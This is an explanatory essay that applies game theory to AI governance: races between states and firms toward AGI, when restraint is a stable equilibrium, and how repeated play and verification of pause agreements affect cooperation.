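# Equilibrium selection among governance regimes for advanced AI

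## What does it mean for a governance regime to be an equilibrium?

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that deals with situations that have more than one possible stable outcome. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and rules for advanced AI involve many such choices. A government considering limits on its AI programme has to guess whether rival governments will limit theirs. A company that wants another month for safety tests has to guess whether its competitors will wait. A governance regime is a lasting pattern of rules and behaviour that emerges from such choices and that the actors expect each other to follow.

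The same actors, with the same interests and technology, can often sustain any of several regimes. They may keep to mutual restraint because each would lose by breaking it, or stay in an all-out race because each would lose by slowing down alone. Proving that one regime is stable therefore doesn't show that it will emerge, since another may be just as stable. Most ideas for dealing with this problem come from economists and philosophers who were thinking about property, traffic and employment rather than AI.

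### Players, strategies and payoffs

Takizawa (2017), in *Masahiko Aoki’s Conception of Institutions*, lists the parts of a game in game theory: a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The number represents how much the player values the result. It need not be money, and if a player cares about other people's safety, the payoff already includes that concern.

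A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own choice. The stag hunt, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, illustrates the idea. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff of the hunter whose choices label the rows.

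| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 3 to 2. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are equilibria because neither hunter gains by switching alone. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter could go from 0 to 2 by switching to hare, and the hare hunter could go from 2 to 3 by switching to stag.

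Each hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If they expect the other to go for the stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 3p on average and hunting hare is worth 2, so stag is the better choice when p is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds the hunters are indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability two thirds, though a slight shift in expectations would upset it. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but a game can have several, as this one does.

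In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium even though both prefer mutual cooperation. In other games, the players want to coordinate but disagree on what to coordinate on. For example, two governments might both prefer a common standard for testing AI models to two separate ones, but each might want the common standard to be its own. Which of these games a race between AI powers resembles depends on the payoffs, especially on how the shared danger compares with the gain from moving ahead alone. The difference matters in practice because mutual trust is enough to solve a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma still have a reason to defect even if they trust each other completely.

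### The actors and their choices

Games over AI rules have more kinds of player than a hunt does, and their choices are of different kinds.

| Actor | What it can choose | What its best choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| States | To speed up or limit national AI programmes; to join agreements, honour them or quietly break them; to admit inspectors | Whether rival states hold back, and whether anyone could tell if they did not |
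| Developers | How much to spend on safety; when to release a model; what to disclose | Competitors' release dates, the chance of an inspection, what customers will pay for |
| Regulators | How often to inspect; whether to punish a breach or let it pass | How many developers comply, and what political support the regulator has |
| Users | To adopt an AI system, avoid it or change supplier | How careful developers are, and whether regulators check |
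| The public | To back or oppose parties, laws and projects that bear on AI | What people believe about the risks, and whether they expect others to act too |

Treating a state or a company as one player simplifies things, since ministries disagree with each other, as do engineers and sales departments. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) even models the AI systems inside firms as separate agents, which face different pressures than their human coworkers do. For most questions about regimes, the five actors in the table are enough.

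The regulator appears in the table because it is a player in the game as well as the enforcer of its rules. Inspectors have budgets, careers and superiors, and what they do depends on what they expect from everyone else. In *Institutions*, Greif and Kingston (2011) make the same point about police officers and judges, arguing that an explanation of why people obey a rule must also explain the behavior of those who enforce it.

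### Rules that nobody follows

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) shows that a rule can stay in the statute book long after the authorities have stopped trying to enforce it. Its example is a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers, which people had forgotten and politicians were still proposing to repeal in 2010. The paper's other example is the highway speed limit of 65 miles per hour in many American states. A good share of the traffic moves at between 65 and 75, and forgetting can't be the explanation because every driver knows the limit.

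Hindriks and Guala sketch how such a pattern sustains itself. It would be pointless for the police to fine everyone who drives at 67, so they fine all cars at 75 or more, some that come close to it, and none between 65 and 70. Drivers then have a reason to stay below 75 but little reason to stay below 65, and given how they drive, the police have a reason to leave most of them alone. Drivers and police are in equilibrium, and someone who watched the road without reading the signs would put the limit at about 75, not the 65 that the legislature set.

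Greif and Kingston argue that the expected behaviour of other people motivates drivers, and that the text of a rule does so only as far as it shapes that expectation. They object to the simpler account, that there is a formal speed limit of 65 and an informal one of 75 and people follow the informal one, because it doesn't explain why people follow one rule and ignore the other. The same could happen in AI. Suppose that a law requires developers to report serious incidents carefully, but the regulator has no staff to check the reports and every company expects its competitors to file the bare minimum. The actual regime would then be one of minimal reporting, despite what the law requires.

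The economist Masahiko Aoki built a general theory of institutions on this idea. In a 2001 book (quoted in Takizawa), he described an institution as "a self-sustaining system of shared beliefs" about how people play a game repeatedly. People choose their strategies based on what they believe others will do, and those strategies together make up an equilibrium. Nobody can observe the equilibrium in all its detail, so people rely on a compressed summary of its main features, such as "everyone here tests before release", which in turn shapes their beliefs about what others will do. *Endogenizing institutions and institutional changes* (Aoki, 2007) then added common knowledge to the definition, requiring that the players know the self-sustaining features of their dealings with each other and know that the others know them.

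An institution in this sense need not be written down. Aoki's example, in *Japan in the Process of Institutional Change* (RIETI, January 2002), was lifetime employment in large Japanese companies. No statute or contract required it. Graduates who joined a big firm expected to stay until retirement, firms expected the same, and the shared expectation bound both sides. Courts did come to treat arbitrary dismissal as illegal, but by Aoki's account they were following the general view, not creating it. Aoki thought that economists who advised Russia in the 1990s had mistaken well-designed laws for institutions and then found that the laws did not produce the intended results.

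Written rules still matter because, where several patterns could sustain themselves, people need some way of knowing which one the others have in mind, and a public text is a good way to show them. Aoki (2015) even held that institutions take the form of rules and ideas that summarise an equilibrium in words. Hindriks and Guala compare the signals people use in their dealings to a traffic light, which gives drivers something to condition their behaviour on. They also compare people with a woodland butterfly, *Pararge aegeria*, whose males settle fights over patches of sunlight in favour of whichever arrived first. This stable convention is the only one open to the butterflies, whereas people can condition their behaviour on new signals and so invent new equilibria, which is why they face a choice among regimes.

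A written rule can coordinate only some kinds of behavior. Greif and Kingston give the example of a law that women drive on the right and men on the left. Such a law is technically feasible, but it would not hold, because drivers who expected others to follow it would have good reason not to. A rule also has to depend on something people can observe. An agreement to cap the computing power used to train an AI model gives each party little basis for deciding how to act if none of them can find out how much the others are using.

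If every party in an AI race speeds up because it expects the others to do so, it makes sense to call the race a governance regime, though a bad one. Expectations hold it in place, and it is as lasting as any treaty. Hindriks and Guala define institutions more narrowly. They exclude mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the hare equilibrium in the stag hunt, because each player can get there without paying any attention to the other. That may be right for the word "institution", but it is narrower than a student of AI governance would want.

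### Selecting an equilibrium and redesigning the game

Discussions of AI policy often confuse two questions. One is which equilibrium of a given game the players will or should reach. The other is whether somebody can change the game, through penalties, subsidies or inspection, so that it has different equilibria. The word "institution" is similarly ambiguous in the theory. Harré notes that Aoki distinguished its use for the formal and informal rules that make up the game from its use for the equilibrium that results from playing it, and wanted to reconcile the two.

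In the stag hunt, selecting the stag equilibrium means leaving every payoff unchanged and bringing each hunter to believe, with a probability p above two thirds, that the other will hunt stag. A promise or a long habit of hunting together might do that. Redesigning the game means changing the payoffs. If a landowner fines anyone who hunts hare 1, the value of a hare falls from 2 to 1. Both equilibria survive, but stag is now the better choice once p exceeds one third, so the hunters need much less trust. A fine above 2 makes hunting hare worse than catching nothing. Stag is then best whatever the other hunter does, and the hare equilibrium disappears. A subsidy can have the same effect. If the landowner promises more than 2 to any hunter left alone with the stag, both will hunt stag and the landowner will never have to pay.

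The same fine can leave the selection problem in place or remove it, depending on how often inspection catches hare hunters. If the fine is 5 and the landowner catches one hare hunter in five, the expected loss is 1 and both equilibria remain. If the landowner catches one in two, the expected loss is 2.5 and only the stag equilibrium remains.

Greif and Kingston recommend separating the two steps this way. The analyst first solves a minimal game without courts or sanctions, then adds, for example, a judge and looks at what changes. They also argue that a sanction works only if those who punish know who broke the rule and are able and willing to act, and if the offender can't escape. The threat must be credible even if nobody ever carries it out.

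These conditions bring back the selection problem. A landowner who can inspect or stay at home is a third player, and the larger game may have an equilibrium in which nobody inspects and everybody hunts hare. Greif and Kingston criticise theories of the state that assume working enforcement because those theories leave open why anyone enforces the rules. The problem is worse among states, which have no equivalent of the landowner. Any penalty for breaking an AI agreement has to come from other states, and each of them will consider whether the rest will join in.

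Redesign still has one clear advantage, which is that it can supply an outside cause of change, such as a new penalty or means of inspection. Greif and Laitin (2004) point out that change seems to require such a cause because nobody in a self-enforcing institution has a reason to depart from the expected behaviour. If payoffs stay the same, many actors have to change their expectations at about the same time, which is hard to arrange.

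### Prediction and recommendation

"Which equilibrium?" can be a request for a forecast or for advice, and a good answer to one may be a poor answer to the other. We can safely predict that Americans will keep driving on the right, but that gives no reason to think the right is better than the left. In the stag hunt, both hunters are better off if they both hunt the stag, which is a strong reason to recommend it. But a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt either animal expects 1.5 from the stag and 2 from the hare, and so will choose the hare. This reasoning underlies the criterion of risk dominance. Similarly, a regime may be the fairest by some standard even though no government expects any other to accept it.

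Predicting which equilibrium will arise and recommending one are not wholly independent. A recommended arrangement that is not an equilibrium will not last long unless somebody also changes the game. Public advice can also change which equilibrium is likely. In a stag hunt, if both hunters hear a respected elder say "stag", and each knows that the other heard it, each has a new reason to expect the other to hunt stag. Such advice would not help two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Aoki did not think that game theory alone could explain which equilibrium a society arrives at, and called for historical and comparative evidence as well, which is still scarce for advanced AI. The criteria of caution, robustness, fairness and prominence should therefore each be judged on whether real actors behave as the criterion implies and on whether they would be right to.

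## When does a race for advanced AI have two stable outcomes?

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how the gain from moving ahead alone compares with the shared danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents a small model of this comparison. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Despite the report's title, the model can produce either game.

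### The one-shot race

In RAND's model, two countries each choose once between restraint ("Baseline") and acceleration ("Accelerated"), at the same time and without knowing the other's choice. A country accelerates by moving resources from reducing risk to making faster progress. Exactly one of the two is certain to develop AGI in the model, so restraint means developing it carefully rather than halting.

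Four numbers describe the situation:

- A is the value of getting to AGI first, which includes new markets, influence over standards and military advantage.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting what the other country developed. It is positive but smaller than A.
- x is the probability that a country showing restraint still gets there first when the other accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance.
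- c is the cost that each country bears if at least one of them accelerates. It covers the misuse of AGI to make weapons, loss of control over the system and instability between great powers.

The next table gives one country's expected payoff. The game is symmetric, so the other country's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | The other restrains | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
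| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose first that the other country restrains. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain in position is d = (0.5 − x)(A − B). But accelerating also brings on the cost c, which nobody would otherwise bear, so it is worthwhile only if d is greater than c.

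If the other country accelerates, restraint lowers a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to x, so the country loses the same amount d. Restraint does not avoid the cost c, because the other country's acceleration has already caused it. Acceleration is therefore the better reply, however large c is.

If d is above c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium. Both would still prefer mutual restraint, since it would spare them c, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If d is below c, each country does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

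### A numerical example

Let A = 12, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Before subtracting c, two countries that make the same choice each expect 7, halfway between 12 and 2. If only one country accelerates, it has a 70% chance of coming first and expects 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9, while the other expects 5. The gain from accelerating alone is d = 0.2 × 10 = 2. Subtracting c in every case where at least one country accelerates gives the payoffs below.

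| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates alone | 8 for the accelerator, 4 for the other | 6 for the accelerator, 2 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 4 each |

At c = 1, a country facing restraint gets 8 instead of 7 by accelerating, and a country facing acceleration gets 6 instead of 4. Both therefore accelerate and get 6 each, although mutual restraint would give them 7 each. At c = 3, a country that breaks mutual restraint drops from 7 to 6, and a country that slows down alone during a race drops from 4 to 2. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

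Two equilibria also appear with the danger unchanged at c = 1 if haste gives a smaller lead (in this example, x above 0.4) or if the prize gap A − B falls below 5. If the countries agree that the winner will give 3 to the loser, the prizes become 9 and 5, d falls to 0.8, and mutual restraint is stable even at c = 1. This depends on the winner keeping the promise after gaining a very powerful technology.

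Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and their payoffs include returns from ordinary progress before then.

### Why a bigger catastrophe doesn't rule out the race

Raising c far enough makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable however high c gets. At c = 10, two racing countries each expect a payoff of −3, but a country that slowed down alone would expect −5, so both keep racing.

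*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar result for firms, which it calls the "cancellation effect". A catastrophe that harms every player equally lowers the payoff of all of a player's options by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one the player prefers. The paper's "suicide region" is the range of conditions in which firms hurry to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In the RAND game, the harm cancels out only when the other country accelerates, because mutual restraint avoids it altogether.

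This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to produce the full cost c. Everyone bears that cost even if the careful country wins the race. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among their model's limitations and note that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

Much of this work grew out of an older model that treats the danger differently, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability level, which determines how fast it could build the technology without precautions, and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The winning team's safety level alone determines the probability of disaster. Enmity measures how much each team minds a rival's victory. A team that cuts its safety improves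 its chance of winning and gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

Under that view of the danger, c falls on both countries in the example game only if the winner accelerated. A lone accelerator wins 70% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.7c when one country accelerates and c when both do. If one country holds back, the other will too when 0.7c is greater than 2, or c is above about 2.9. If one country accelerates, holding back reduces the other's expected harm by 0.3c but loses it 2 in position, so it holds back only when c is above about 6.7. There are now three ranges of c instead of two. Only the race is stable below 2.9, both outcomes are stable between 2.9 and 6.7, and only restraint is stable above 6.7. At c = 3 the game still has two equilibria, but mutual restraint barely holds, because a country that accelerated alone would get 6.9 instead of 7.

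The upper threshold depends on the careful country having some chance of winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models a choice between building superintelligence and not building it, so a country that holds back can't win. Holding back then doesn't reduce the danger from a rival that builds, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium unless doom is certain. In the comments, the post's author adds that if a losing AI can also cause the catastrophe, a second builder increases the danger, and a mutual pause is the only equilibrium when the probability of doom is high enough.

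Mutual acceleration can also stop being an equilibrium because rivals see each other's moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further above it. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, one where both firms always race and one where both keep pace with safety. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both patterns are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is high.

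A firm in this model can pause and leave its rival alone in front. The rival's own speed then determines the danger, and if the danger is great enough, the rival will want to pause too. The example game behaves the same way at c = 3 if one country moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. If the first country restrains, the second gets 7 by restraining and 6 by accelerating, so it restrains. If the first accelerates, the second gets 4 by accelerating and 2 by restraining, so it accelerates. The first country therefore gets 7 if it restrains and 4 if it accelerates, so the race is no longer an equilibrium. At c = 1 the order of moves makes no difference, because the second country accelerates in either case.

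The RAND result therefore assumes that each country chooses only once, without seeing its rival's choice, and that one country accelerating alone creates the full danger. If either condition fails, the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can remove the bad equilibrium. It is uncertain how far the first condition fails in practice, because governments and companies can watch each other's data centres but often cannot see what happens inside them. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities.

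### Which game is the real race?

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. They think the United States would gain by racing whether or not China does, so an agreement to slow down would fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write out the payoffs this view implies, then dispute them. They argue that racing increases several kinds of risk, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The third argument depends on opponents being able to respond, which a one-shot prisoner's dilemma excludes.

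Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two main premises used to justify racing also imply three dangers of doing so. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that care above all about survival. First, rivals who foresee such an advantage have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Second, a system strong enough to defeat a great power's military would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Third, if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country.

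They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better to cooperate if the other cooperates (10 rather than 2) and to defect if the other defects (1 rather than 0).

This conclusion requires each state to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Preferring mutual restraint to a mutual race isn't enough, because players in a prisoner's dilemma have that preference too. The three dangers support the requirement in different ways in the RAND game. Loss of control is a shared cost, so it belongs in c. The concentration of power at home lowers A, the value of winning. The risk of attack falls mainly on the state that races, so it works like a fine on acceleration. Unlike a larger c, a large enough fine could make restraint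 the best reply even to a racing rival. In the example game, it would have to cost each accelerator more than 2, on top of c. Katzke and Futerman don't go that far, since they hold that a state should still race if its rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on a similar private cost when it proposes legal liability as a deterrent to unsafe deployment.

Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which a state concerned only with survival would build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Building is then the safer choice. But if inspections convinced the United States that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, holding back would be safer. The state's expectation about the other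 side has changed but its values have not, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, first models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation on a nonproliferation agreement appear only when the model includes accumulating existential and systemic risks, such as misuse and misalignment.

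Root therefore disagrees less with Katzke and Futerman than their starting points suggest. All three think a large enough danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate. But Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of an attack on AI projects as a reason not to start a race, while Root thinks the possibility of striking first adds to the instability. Both views could be right at different stages, since the fear of attack may discourage a state from starting a project but hurry a state that is close to finishing one.

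How large the danger must be depends on how one values the outcomes. The LessWrong post's model assigns a value of zero to the outcome where nobody builds. If doom is n times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a restrained rival prefers to hold back once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(1 + n). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival isn't in the formula, because a state deciding whether to break a mutual pause has nobody to lose to. It affects the decision only when a state expects the rival to build.

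The value of n is open to dispute. One commenter on the post points out that someone who considers the whole future the winner could shape might think winning is at least as good as doom is bad, and that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live far longer. Leaders who think this way could be in a prisoner's dilemma at risk levels that would put more cautious people in a stag hunt.

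Public statements give some evidence about the preferences of company leaders. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would join it. He answered, "I think so," which is the preference of a player in a stag hunt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would also prefer a joint pause, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This evidence is limited because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to believe that it will pause if they do.

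For there to be two equilibria, both sides must also regard the danger as large. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries share one assessment of the risks. Suppose instead that in the example game one power believes that c is 1, the other believes that it is 3, and each knows what the other thinks. The first accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. The second would match restraint, but it expects the first to accelerate, so it accelerates too. Mutual acceleration is then the only equilibrium, even though one power sees the situation as a stag hunt. New evidence of danger would make mutual restraint a second equilibrium only if it convinced the less worried government, because the other is already willing to match restraint.

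### Races among several firms

More than two companies are racing, and they divide their resources between speed and safety in varying proportions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this division. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. As in the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the firms decide only once. One participant in *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2016 model, objects to this simplification because a laboratory might spend much more on safety once its leaders came to believe that their current work was dangerous.

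In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms puts a larger share of the pool into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The two countries that keep racing at c = 10 are in the same position.

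The effect of a limit on computing power or other resources also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical number the market is on. In a market with few firms, extra resources may reduce the risk because the firms can do more safety work alongside development. A cap that makes sense in a market with many firms could therefore increase the risk in a market with few.

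In this model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, the others slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this helps explain why companies call for regulation of their own industry. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety to keep up.

The response to commitments doesn't show that this race also has a fast equilibrium and a slow one, because a commitment can slow a rival even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of two firms chooses a speed equal to 3 plus half of the other's speed. In the only equilibrium, both choose 6. If one firm binds itself to a speed of 4, the other slows to 5. The paper's abstract refers to "the equilibrium allocation" in the singular, and the results it reports concern how that allocation shifts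 with the number of firms and their resources, but that wording doesn't establish that the equilibrium is unique.

When the commitment ended, the firm that had bound itself to 4 would want to go at 5.5, its rival would speed up in response, and both would gradually return to 6. In the example game at c = 3, by contrast, a temporary commitment could have a lasting effect, because once each country expected the other to hold back, neither would gain by accelerating after the commitment expired.

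## How do repeated play and verification multiply the stable outcomes?

Governments and companies revise their AI programmes every year, so each can respond to what a rival did the year before. A country tempted to break a pact must therefore weigh the immediate gain against the rival's later reaction. Fear of that reaction can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. But it can also make many other patterns stable, including some that favour one side, so repetition gives the players more equilibria to choose from.

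### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published a proof. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) analyzes players who repeat the same game forever and value later payoffs somewhat less than present ones. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures their patience. At 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. Each player also has a floor, the highest payoff they can secure when everyone else tries to keep it low.

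Fudenberg and Maskin prove that if two players repeat a game and are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than they could guarantee themselves. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

Suppose two AI powers play the example game at c = 1 every year forever, collecting its payoffs each time, and both would accelerate permanently after any departure from the expected pattern. A country's floor is 6 a year, because it can always get at least that much by accelerating. Each of the patterns below is an equilibrium if the discount factor is high enough.

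| Expected pattern | Average payoffs | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both always accelerate | 6 and 6 | Any |
| Both always restrain | 7 and 7 | 0.5 |
| Both restrain one year and accelerate the next | 6.5 and 6.5 | 0.71 |
| Both restrain, except that the first country accelerates alone every fourth year | 7.25 and 6.25 | 0.89 |

A country that breaks permanent restraint gets 8 instead of 7 in the first year and 6 instead of 7 in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.5, the later losses add up to exactly 1, so the breach no longer brings a net gain. In the last pattern, the second country tolerates its rival's periodic sprints because the alternative is a race every year. If the players are patient enough, the favoured country's average can come close to 7.33 while the other gets barely more than 6.

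Enough patience therefore makes mutual restraint a possible equilibrium, but does not select it over the other patterns. The unequal pattern requires more patience than the equal one, but very patient players can sustain both, and a permanent race is an equilibrium at every discount factor.

The players must be willing to carry out the threats behind these patterns. They would carry out a threat of permanent acceleration, since mutual acceleration is an equilibrium of the one-shot race. Fudenberg and Maskin credit this kind of punishment to the economist James Friedman. Their own proof uses a temporary punishment, in which the players hold an offender to the floor for a set number of rounds and then return to the old pattern. Since punishing may lower the punishers' own payoffs, anyone who fails to take part becomes the next target.

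If players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Fudenberg and Maskin note that something like the folk theorem can hold even over a fixed number of rounds if the one-shot game already has several equilibria, as the example game does at c = 3.

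Reputation can also sustain cooperation in a long game with a known end. If there is a small chance that a player is "irrational" and would carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them, a rational player may benefit from leaving others unsure which type they are. Each assumption about the irrational type tends to leave fewer equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the assumption can recover the whole range of outcomes that the endless game allows.

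### A race that ends when AGI arrives

An AI race differs from the standard repeated game because AGI arrives only once. In the repeated model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between restraint and acceleration in each round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect a return from ordinary progress and choose again. Otherwise, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot race.

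The interim returns depend on what both countries did in the round:

- C goes to each country if both restrain.
- D goes to each country if both accelerate.
- If only one accelerates, it receives F and the country that restrains receives E.

Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country picks one course and keeps to it until AGI arrives. An average of p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI, and each country collects its interim return in each of them. Mutual restraint is stable if d − c is less than [p/(1 − p)](C − F). In the example game at c = 1, d − c is 1, so a careful country would have to earn more from ordinary progress than a country that accelerates alone, by more than 1 per round at p = 0.5 or about 0.11 per round at p = 0.9.

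Restraint is easier to sustain when countries can react to each other. Under the strategy known as grim trigger, both restrain until one of them accelerates, and from the next round on both accelerate permanently. Rearranged, the condition under which neither country wants to break the pact is:

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)d + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by a breach. The shared danger c becomes certain, because someone will be accelerating when AGI arrives, and the country gives up the difference between C and D for the remaining rounds. The right side is what it gains. The advantage d matters only if AGI arrives in the same round as the breach, which happens with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the country gets F instead of D for one round.

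Suppose that c = 1 and d = 2, as before, and that C = 2, D = 1, E = 0 and F = 4. These interim returns are invented, but they make acceleration tempting in every round.

| p | Average number of rounds until AGI | Cost of a breach | Gain from a breach | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.2 | No |

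The gain from a breach changes little between the first row and the last, while the loss from it falls by almost 90%. A threat to race for years deters a country that expects to wait years for AGI, but has little effect on one that expects AGI next year. With these numbers, restraint fails once p drops below about 0.62, meaning the chance of AGI arriving in the current round exceeds 38%.

At c = 3, every figure in the cost column is 2 higher, and the pact holds at any p. The nearness of AGI is therefore most dangerous to agreements in the prisoner's dilemma, where restraint depends on the threat of later punishment. If the shared danger outweighs the gain in position by enough, restraint can hold even in the last round. Permanent acceleration is also an equilibrium in all these cases, because a country that slowed down alone would lose both position and income.

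Assuming that p never changes may make the pact look sturdier than it is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of AGI may grow as knowledge accumulates. Suppose that at c = 1 both countries know that p will fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in a particular year and expect the pact to end then. In the year before, neither has any future restraint to lose, so both accelerate. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, so the pact unravels back to the present, as it does with a known last round. Uncertainty about the timing of AGI may help prevent this.

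Second, a head start in the model lasts only one round. If the first country to accelerate kept its advantage until AGI arrived, the gain in position would be the full d instead of (1 − p)d. In the numerical example, restraint would then require p above about 0.77 instead of 0.62.

The folk theorem shows only that patient rivals can sustain restraint, so it is compatible with Root's finding that repetition worsens the rivalry.

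### How much verification is enough?

Grim trigger works only if each country can tell when the other has broken the pact. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to players who cannot see each other's actions and must rely on public signals that are partly random. Its central condition is that one player's deviation can be distinguished from another's using the signals. Inspections of named data centres could meet this condition, but a wave of cyberattacks by an AI model of unknown origin would not, because it would look the same whichever country had built the model. When the signals are good enough, the theorem again supports the whole range of outcomes above the floor, including unequal ones.

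Verification can deter cheating even when it is far from perfect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause AI development, pay for monitoring, and then each decide whether to advance in secret. If monitoring exposes one country in time, the other restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets no more than it would in an open race. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond, and 1 in an open race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, so a government that wants to prevent a secret advance, as well as make it unprofitable, needs far more monitoring.

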